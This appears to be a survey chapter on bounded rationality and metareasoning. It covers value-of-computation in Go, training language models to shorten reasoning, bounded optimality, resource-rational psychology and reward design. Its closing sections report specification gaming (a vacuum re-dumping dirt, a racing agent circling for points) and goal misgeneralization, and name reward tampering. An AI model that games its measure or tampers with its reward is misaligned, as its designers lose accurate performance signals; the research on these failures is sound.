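*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice of computations as a separate Markov decision process, called a *metalevel decision problem*. The state is the list of results so far. At each step the agent either does another computation, which lowers its utility by $c$, or stops and receives the expected utility of the action that now looks best. A perfect policy would look any number of steps ahead. In the example above, it would check one of B's features, and then check the other only if the first result was good.

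Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the single-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon. They also prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the expected gain from knowing everything, divided by $c$. With A worth 10 and B worth 4 or 14, that gain is 2. If the agent could learn about B only through many noisy simulations, with $c = 0.1$ for each, it should run no more than 20 on average.

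The best policy for deciding when to stop thinking can sometimes spend more time on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent can simulate the second action quickly. While the simulated successes and failures are nearly balanced, another simulation is worth the time it takes, however long the agent has already spent. The results may stay balanced for any length of time, so there is no upper limit on how long the agent may continue, although it eventually stops with probability one.

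#### Simulations and slot machines

By 2012, the leading Go programs chose moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. They played out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favoured the moves that did well. A popular method called UCT treated the choice of which move to simulate next as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls.

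Hay and colleagues argue that bandit problems are the wrong model for choosing which moves to simulate. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore simulate poor-looking moves too rarely. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed for a gambler who keeps playing.

The two problems also differ mathematically. In a standard bandit problem with independent machines and discounted winnings, the gambler can score each machine on its own record alone and always play the one with the highest score. No such scoring works for computations, because the best computation to do first can depend on the value of another option. Suppose one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. The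 agent can find out the exact value of either uncertain option, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its final result. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should check the riskier option first, for an expected net value of 1.05 rather than 1.01. If the known option is worth 1, it should check the safer one first, for 1.20 rather than 1.14.

#### Results in Go

Hay and colleagues tested their approach by modifying Pachi, a strong Go program. Their version used the value of information to pick simulations for the immediate move and UCT for positions further ahead. If no simulation's value reached a set threshold, it stopped and saved its remaining simulations for later moves. Its opponent was Pachi's UCT engine, which could also save unused simulations but had its own stopping rule. The two programs played 1,000 games in each condition on a 9 × 9 board.

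The new version won 64% of 1,000 games when each side had 10,000 simulations per move, which is far too many wins to be luck. Its advantage was greatest with an intermediate number of simulations. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the simulations it saved added little to later moves. The experiment tested the new stopping rule together with the new way of choosing simulations, so it did not measure how much each contributed.

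The theory covers only the choice among immediate moves. Deeper in the tree, a simulation is meant to improve the estimate of a position, and Hay and colleagues had no better method to propose there than UCT. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) concludes that their formalism is not a full decision-theoretic account of tree search, and proposes a probabilistic model of the search itself.

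### Language models that choose how much to reason

Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. They produce it in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes time and money to generate. Reasoning usually helps with mathematics and logic but adds little on many other questions, so a model that reasons at length about everything wastes much of the time and money spent on it.

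De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to economize, with a reward based on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, the reward for a chain of thought $z$ is

$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain and $\gamma$ sets the price of a token. If two chains both raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the shorter one earns more. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains per question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average for that question.

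They used two small models from Meta and four sets of questions, covering school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. One comparison method, STaR, trains a model on chains that lead to correct answers and ignores their length. Averaged over the four sets, the results were as follows, with accuracy on a rescaled measure:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Tokens |
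|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 53.2% | 259 | 60.9% | 270 |

The new reward cut the number of tokens by 23% and 32% compared with STaR. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. To test whether the models had learned to adapt the length of their reasoning or only to shorten it, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the original model could answer without reasoning from those that it could not. All the methods produced shorter chains on the easy questions, but the gap was larger with the new reward, reaching about 50% on the smaller model.

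This training avoids the regress much as Russell and Wefald did. Calculating the reward requires the correct answer, so only the trainers can do it, before anyone uses the model. The finished model has learned to reason for longer on some questions, but it never computes the value of its next step. The reward also differs from Russell and Wefald's original definition. A chain that raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 90% is rewarded, but it has no value under their definition, because a model that always gives its most probable answer would have been right without it.

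A fixed penalty per token is also too simple when several questions share a token budget. The penalty should then reflect what the token could have achieved on another question, just as using a simulation in the Go experiment meant giving up its possible use on a later move. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models take this into account. It gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with the points for each question visible and one token budget for the whole exam. Five were open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

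The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens. The five open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted about 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and hardly more in 20-question exams. In the longest exams, the effort a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its points. Working in order is sensible when all the questions are worth the same, but hard to defend when some are worth 15 points and others 1, as they could be in the exams used for the second correlation.

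When Fan and colleagues told the models to plan how to use the budget, the models spread their effort over more questions but still did not favour the valuable ones. Language models may still be able to learn this skill, since the experiment tested existing models without training them for the task. Fan and colleagues cite one attempt at such training, a 2026 method called ROI-Reasoning, in which a model learns to solve or skip each question under a shared token limit, though it must still take the questions in a fixed order.

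## The best program a machine can run

An agent that reasons about its own reasoning needs time for that too. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by changing what the designer optimizes. They compare four standards of rationality, which a chess program under tournament rules can illustrate.

### Four standards for a chess program

Suppose the program runs on an ordinary PC and has about three minutes per move.

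*Perfect rationality* means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, with no allowance for the time needed to work it out. To meet this standard, the program would have to find the best move in every position before its time ran out, which no PC can do.

A program has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns the action that was best when it began deliberating. A game-playing program that searches every line of play to its end has this property, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI researchers mostly built programs of this kind and then tried to speed them up. They suspect that such programs are poor starting points, because the best program for a limited machine may look quite different.

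*Metalevel rationality* is Good's type II rationality, applied to each decision. A program with metalevel rationality examines the sequence of positions that leads to the best move, out of all the sequences it could examine in three minutes. But finding that sequence may take longer than finding the move. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) quotes Russell's 1997 article *Rationality and Intelligence*, in which he calls perfect rationality "unattainable" at the metalevel too, and calculative rationality "useless" there.

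*Bounded optimality* means running the program that scores best among all programs the given machine can run. For chess on a particular PC, this is the program that wins the most points on average in tournament games. It may play badly in some positions, because any program that handled those positions better would lose more points elsewhere.

Horvitz introduced the term in 1987. *Bounded optimality*, a page on his website, stresses that the designer has to consider a system's responses to a whole sequence of challenges over time. Russell preferred this standard as a definition of intelligence in his 1997 article and still did in a 2016 update. (The "bounded" agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues are something else. Their definition limits how often an agent fails, not what hardware it has.)

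Russell and Subramanian write perfect rationality and bounded optimality as two maximizations:

$$f_{opt}=\operatorname{argmax}_{f}V(f,\mathbf{E})\qquad\qquad l_{opt}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, $V$ is the average score over them, and "argmax" means the choice that makes $V$ largest. The first formula ranges over all agent functions, and the best one is usually one that no program on the machine can produce. The second ranges only over programs $l$ that the machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is based on what each one does on $M$, including any games it loses on time. An 8-megabyte memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since there are finitely many programs, at least one must have the highest score.

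In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell explains that he wanted a definition that was certain to have a solution. Philosophers have a related principle, "ought implies can", which *Resource Bounded Agents* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as a possible limit on norms of rationality. Some philosophers had also moved from judging single acts to judging general policies. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett, who used a philosophy department's procedure for admitting PhD students to argue that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

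Russell accepts the surprising consequence that the notion of a rational *action* makes no sense for a bounded system, and that one can only ask which program does best on average. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that the best of all policies generally remains the best as events unfold, but the best policy within a restricted class may not. Suppose a chess program has room to store either openings or endgames. Openings come up in every game, so the best program stores those. But if a particular game reaches a difficult endgame, a program that stores endgames would do better from that point on.

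### A mail sorter with a provably best program

Nobody knows the best chess program for an 8-megabyte PC, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a much simpler agent, modelled on a machine that reads postcodes and drops letters into bins. Each letter is a separate episode. The agent has a set of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, each with a run time $t$ and a quality $q$, the average reward for following its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the agent follows the recommendation of the finished procedure with the highest $q$.

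If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program is a single procedure, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces utility by $c$, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the largest $q-ct$.

A random deadline makes lists useful. The next letter may arrive at any moment, and the agent then has to act at once on whatever answer it has. Let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$-th procedure finishes, $Q_i$ the best quality available by then, and $P_d(t)$ the probability that the deadline arrives by time $t$. The value of a list of $m$ procedures is

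$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[P_d(T_{i+1})-P_d(T_i)\right]Q_i$$

with $P_d(T_{m+1})$ set to 1. Each quality counts in proportion to the chance that the deadline arrives while it is the best available.

In Russell and Subramanian's example, the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a 10-second interval. The three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the agent runs them in that order, it has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 for the next 5, and one of quality 0.5 for the last 3. The third procedure would finish after 14 seconds, so it never contributes.

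| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All three in order | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second alone | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third alone | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

The procedure that gives the best answer is therefore the worst of these programs, because it usually finishes too late. The first two programs tie because every procedure in this example delivers the same quality per second, 0.1. Running a quick procedure $a$ before a better one $b$ gives the agent an answer of quality $q_a$ during the $t_b$ seconds that $b$ takes, but it delays $b$'s answer by $t_a$ seconds. With a uniform deadline that leaves time for both, this is worthwhile if $q_a t_b > q_b t_a$, that is, if $a$ delivers more quality per second than $b$. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.3 instead, running it before the 5-second one would raise the value to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is more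 than any single procedure would achieve.

At least one best list has its procedures in order of increasing quality, so the designer can ignore lists in any other order. With 40 procedures, that still leaves 2<sup>40</sup> lists, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that avoids trying them all by building the best list from the best shorter ones. For 40 procedures and a uniform deadline longer than their combined run time, it takes on the order of 40<sup>2</sup> = 1,600 steps.

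Russell and Subramanian then simulated a mail sorter with 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. They assumed that a network running for $t$ seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. The machine could also reject a letter immediately, for a smaller reward than sorting it correctly. At the best feeding speed, about six letters a minute, the best list earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable, because the machine usually had some answer ready when a letter came early. The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, and they did not test the program on a real sorter.

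### One program for every deadline

A result about one machine may no longer hold after a hardware upgrade. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors. They treat an algorithm that always takes twice as long as another as equally good, and consider it worse only if the ratio of their running times grows without limit as the inputs get larger.

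Russell and Subramanian carry this over to agents. Let $V^*(l,M,n,\mathbf{E})$ be the lowest score that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. A program $l$ has *asymptotic bounded optimality* if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

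The program can match any other on sufficiently complex problems if it runs on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. The ordinary notion of an optimal algorithm is the special case in which only correct answers have value and earlier ones have more.

A program can have this property whatever the deadline turns out to be. A construction from earlier work by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, until it has to act. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second procedure for 2 seconds and again for 4, and the 7-second procedure for 8.

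Suppose a rival acts after $t$ seconds. Take the first deadline on the doubling list that is at least $t$, which must be less than $2t$. The program for that deadline is at least as good as the rival, since it has at least as much time. Because the deadlines double, running it and all the earlier programs takes less than $4t$ seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore has an answer at least as good as the rival's before the rival acts.

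In the 10-second example, the faster machine finishes the 2-second procedure after 0.5 seconds and the 7-second one after 2.75 seconds. The universal program then has a value of about 0.55. The best possible program for that deadline has a value of 0.25 on the original machine and about 0.58 on the faster one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the hardware, and not knowing how the deadlines are distributed lowers the universal program's value only slightly.

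The agent needs to know when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, as in the mail sorter, the agent stops at the signal. If there is no deadline but delay reduces utility at a fixed rate, somebody has to supply an aspiration level at which the agent should stop.

Ignoring constant factors does more harm in a theory of agents than in a theory of algorithms. A taxi that needs a computer four times as fast may be affordable, but one that needs a computer a million times as fast is useless, and both can satisfy the definition. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge this, saying they would be happy with such a program "unless *k* were enormous".

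### Harder to find than to define

Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design, but he expects designers to fall well short of it. Bounded optimality requires the designer, rather than the agent, to do the optimizing. He argues that for any reasonably complex task, finding the best program is intractable, and proving that a given program is the best may be too.

Das replies that the designer has to find the best program only once, while a metalevel rational agent would have to solve a hard problem for every decision. The designer can also use a larger computer and take months over the search. This is a good reason to move the work to the designer, but it does not make the work feasible. A designer can still compare programs without knowing the best one, and should use whichever scores higher on the same machine and tasks. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* goes further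 and treats rationality as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer.

The best program also depends on which problems the designer expects, and Das sees no obvious way to specify them. If the expectations are wrong, the program may be the best for a world that doesn't exist. They can also be too narrow. If a chess program only ever had to play from one position against one predictable opponent, the best program would be a stored list of moves. Listing every task separately doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that has to hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets on one computer may be the best overall without being the best at any of them, because the tasks share its limited resources. Das recommends testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible. The asymptotic definition makes the standard less dependent on the machine, but it doesn't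 correct mistaken expectations.

Another complaint is that bounded optimality defines success without saying how to achieve it. Das imagines an agent called Mary who sees 100 examples one at a time. For each, she predicts whether a value is 0 or 1 and earns a point if she is right. Fully updating her beliefs by the laws of probability would take too much computation. She could use a support vector machine, boosted decision trees or a simple online rule, but none of these is clearly the best across domains, even if her resources are specified exactly. Das advises using the best *known* program, the one we would choose if we had to hand over control of our own behaviour in that domain.

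Russell and Subramanian offer part of a method by showing that a designer can learn the mail sorter's procedures from examples. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program is within $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$ of the best. They also expected learning to play a large part in finding more complex designs. Training a neural network of fixed size on a large set of tasks resembles a search for the best program on a given machine, although the search is not guaranteed to find it.

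Some recent work sets a lower standard instead. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) follows Simon and requires only a course of action that looks adequate, given the agent's information, resources, authority and time. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) keeps an ideal but uses it to measure wasted effort, dividing the resources an AI agent uses on a task by the minimum necessary. This works for test tasks with a known minimum, but most real tasks don't have one.

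### People as well-designed limited machines

Psychologists have documented many ways people depart from expected utility theory. According to an essay published by Edge, the theory may be the wrong standard for judging human decisions, partly because it leaves out the time a decision takes.

In 2015, Samuel Gershman, Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed computational rationality as a common framework for studying brains, minds and machines. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a closely related method, *resource-rational analysis*, which they set out in full in 2020. For a brain $B$ that can carry out a set of mental strategies $H_B$, the resource-rational strategy is, in simplified form,

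$$h^*=\operatorname{argmax}_{h\in H_B}E\left[U(h)-cost(h)\right]$$

where $U(h)$ is the utility of the result and $cost(h)$ the price of the time and effort. A researcher specifies the problem, the available strategies and their costs, calculates the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

The cost term is the main difference from Russell and Subramanian's formula, which restricts the set of programs but has no separate term for computation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* identifies restricting the programs and adding a cost term as the two main formal approaches to bounded rationality. Lieder and Griffiths combine them. A cost term makes sense if a researcher studies one task at a time, because effort the agent spends on that task is unavailable for others.

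In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues published a calculation showing how little thought can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a person has to choose between two options, one of which is right, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who always knows the probability and picks the likelier option is right 75% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome at random, according to that probability, and acts on it is right 67% of the time. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority raises this only to 70%. If there are many decisions to make, the time needed to imagine more outcomes is often better spent on the next decision.

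In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues tested whether people plan this way. Planning is normally hidden, so the researchers designed a task that made its steps visible. Participants saw a network of locations on a screen, each with a hidden gain or loss. They could click on a location to reveal its value, but each click had a cost. When they had seen enough, they chose a route through the network and received the total of the values along it.

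The researchers treated the choice of clicks as the kind of decision process Hay and colleagues had defined, and calculated the best clicking strategy. Suppose there are two routes, each with a near stop worth +2 or −2 and a far stop worth +10 or −10, and a click costs 1. Revealing a far stop lets the player take that route if the value is +10 and the other route if it is −10, for an average gain of 5 before the cost. Revealing a near stop gains an average of only 1, which equals the cost of the click. The best strategy is therefore to start at the far end and work backwards, but if the large amounts were at the near stops, the player should start there.

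Callaway and colleagues compared participants' clicks with the calculated best strategy and with rules of thumb such as *best-first search*, which always explores the route that currently looks most promising. Each rule came close to the best strategy in some versions of the task and did poorly in others. People adapted to the version they faced, and the best strategy described their behaviour better overall than any single rule. They also departed from it systematically, which the researchers thought might reflect further mental limits that the model left out. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust how they plan according to what planning is worth. It is weaker evidence about unaided thought, because the researchers set the price of a click and the equivalent for a thought is unknown.

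Russell says that with enough assumptions one can show that people's apparent mistakes come from a program well designed for human hardware. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that predicted behaviour depends on how mental cost is represented. A researcher who can choose the cost after seeing the data can explain almost anything, so the convincing studies fix the costs first and then predict how behaviour will change. The framework has nevertheless spread beyond psychology. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), some proposals for AI safety use it because the people an AI system serves have limited cognitive abilities and perhaps no consistent preferences.

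### Betting on the digits of pi

Bounded optimality also assumes that the designer can work out how well each program would do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider a choice between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Perfect rationality requires the agent to calculate the digit, which is almost certainly impossible in practice. It seems sensible to treat the digit as a coin toss and take the 0.6. But if the digit is 1, the program that scores best on this single choice is one that bets on the digit, and the designer can't calculate it either.

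Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask what an agent should learn over an endless series of choices. At each step, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis repeatedly and the rewards have fallen increasingly short of the promises in total.

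Suppose that at each step the agent can take a known sum $x$ or bet on a new, remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly $x$. That promise is always accurate, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x$. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn at least the larger of $x$ and 0.5 on average. It can do this only by betting when $x$ is below 0.5 and taking the sum when $x$ is above 0.5, except on a vanishing share of steps.

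Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction at every step. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but small allowances let it bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, though under mild conditions no agent that runs within the same time limit as its hypotheses can meet the criterion.

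The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was about to take and would then prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that taking the second option always pays 0, and settles on the first.

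Such predictions are common in games, where each player reasons about the others. Russell and Subramanian describe an earlier result in which limits on the players change the outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players without limits betray each other in every round when the number of rounds is fixed. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can have an essentially cooperative equilibrium. Boundedly rational inductive agents can also learn to cooperate, even though they care only about the current round. However, the theorem behind this last result allows almost any outcome in which each player gets more than it could guarantee alone, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

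Designers usually cannot find the program that bounded optimality defines as best, but they can build one that satisfies this theory. However, the theory's guarantees hold only in the limit, so the agent may behave badly for any finite time. A related theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which assigns probabilities to logical statements, has a similar limitation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the related theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

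*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes *work-bounded complexity*, the length of the shortest extra input that would let an agent reach a required level of performance within a given amount of computational work, starting from its current state. Allowing more work can reduce the input needed. For example, a calculator must be given a square root only if it lacks the time to compute it by Newton's method. Because the measure depends on the agent's current state, it also reflects anything useful that the agent has already built or stored. Russell and Subramanian had left that case open in 1995. They expected that a learning agent with too small a program might never settle on one best design, and would have to keep rewriting itself as its old program became obsolete.

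## The designer's measure and the agent's own utility

A designer compares candidate programs using an external performance measure, which the best program need not contain. For example, Russell and Norvig point out in their third edition that the three-line vacuum program is rational but does not represent its utility function. By contrast, they call a utility-based agent's utility function an "internalization of the performance measure".

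An agent may therefore have no utility function, one that exactly matches the designer's measure, or one that differs from it, whether deliberately or by accident. If the measure is flawed, a utility function that matches it exactly will have the same flaws.

### Scoring a robot by the dirt it collects

A designer might score a vacuum robot by the amount of dirt it collects in a shift. In a footnote to the first edition, Russell and Norvig warn that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. In the third edition, the robot dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again.

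Suppose a floor holds 1 kg of dirt, takes an hour to clean, and the robot is scored by the weight of dirt it collects. In an eight-hour shift, a robot that cleans the floor once scores 1 kg, while a robot that keeps dumping the dirt and collecting it again scores 8 kg. The second robot is rational by the textbook's definition, and its utility function may match the measure perfectly. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. If the robots instead earn a point for each clean square at each time step, the first wins easily because its floor is clean for seven of the eight hours. According to the footnote, however, it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh dirt, which helps explain why a designer might choose the wrong measure.

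Even the better measure gives the same score to a robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks, if the average cleanliness is the same. A designer who prefers the steady robot has to make the points depend on a record of the past few hours as well as on the current state of the floor.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a reward captures a designer's preferences if the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when, from some time onward, the first has the higher expected total reward. Some consistent preferences fail this test, because a reward can capture preferences only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and a further one about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

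A designer with a satisfactory measure still has to decide whether to build it into the agent. Russell and Norvig favour building it in because one general-purpose algorithm can then make rational decisions for any utility function. Otherwise, the designer has to work out good behaviour separately for every task.

### Giving a limited agent a different reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward that it receives as it acts. Researchers usually give the agent the same reward that they use to judge it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the two. They take an agent $A$ with fixed methods of learning, and look for the reward function $R$ that leads it to the best results on a separate measure $F$:

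$$R^*=\operatorname{argmax}_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\,E\left[F(h)\right],\qquad h\sim\langle A(R),\mu\rangle$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment drawn from those the agent might face, and $h$ is the history that results when the agent pursues $R$ in it. This is the *optimal reward problem*. It resembles Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program, except that only the reward varies.

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It earns a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it cannot eat while thirsty, and a meal satisfies it for only one step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

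| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. There, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. Too large a penalty did harm, though, because an animal that gained too much reward from drinking didn't eat often enough.

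An animal that could plan perfectly would drink in order to eat, without any reward for drinking. This animal learns by trial and error, and a drink may come many steps before the meal it makes possible, so the penalty provides immediate feedback.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this is generally why a different reward helps. Their simulated bird searches three corridors for a worm. After it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. In one version, the bird cannot see the worm until it reaches it, and has no memory of where it has already looked. The alternative reward adds a bonus for actions that the bird has not recently taken in its current location. The results, scaled to 100,000 steps, were:

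| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | about 1 |
| Acting at random | 600 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 7,450 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 11,530 |

The bird given the designer's own reward did about 700 times worse than chance, presumably because it kept repeating the same moves. In the best reward Sorg and colleagues found, novelty had nearly seven times the weight of eating.

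In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The worm was never more than eight steps away, so a bird that planned that far did best with the designer's own reward. For a bird that planned less far ahead, a tuned reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a different reward. If so, a designer who upgrades the agent's planner should also reconsider its reward, since a bonus that once made up for a weakness might now distract the agent.

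Most of these environments were tiny and designed to expose a particular limit, but a tuned reward also helped on a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. To find a good reward, the researchers had to simulate many agents in the environments where they would act. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues therefore made this search part of the agent's own computation. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) studies rewards that change as the agent learns. In a simple case, the designer first penalizes only the worst action. Once the agent stops taking that action, the designer penalizes the next worst as well, and so on.

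The textbook's "internalization" is good advice for an agent that can maximize its utility perfectly, but a limited agent may serve the designer better if its utility differs from the designer's measure.

### When the measure is wrong

Accidental differences can arise in several places:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The agent scores well on a measure that misses what the designer wanted | Dumping dirt |
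| Goal misgeneralization | The measure is right, but the agent learns to pursue something else | Running past a coin |
| Reward tampering | The agent changes the score itself or the process that computes it | Editing the code that assigns the reward |

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. They had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

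The targets were a *shaping reward*, which encourages an agent along the way to its goal. DeepMind (2020) notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had proved in 1999 that a shaping reward is safe if it has the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a move, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\Phi$ is the distance covered along the course and there is no discounting. A boat that goes around the lagoon gains points on the way out and loses the same number on the way back, so circling earns nothing.

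This protects the measure only from the added hints, and the measure may itself be a rough substitute for what the designer wants. A substitute is safe if an agent that improves on it never does worse by the true standard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that a safe substitute is almost never possible if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. The substitute is then safe only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true standard, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Otherwise, because the agent can adjust its probabilities by tiny amounts in any direction, some adjustment will raise one score while lowering the other. The proof does not establish how large the loss is or whether an agent will find such an adjustment. Safe substitutes do exist if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from.

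### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent trained on a correct measure may not learn to pursue it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

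The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in training, so the agent could learn either goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that ran into walls would fail in a different and usually less dangerous way.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A third agent learned to collect keys in a maze where only opening chests earned points. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one made sense. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting them before opening the remaining chests.

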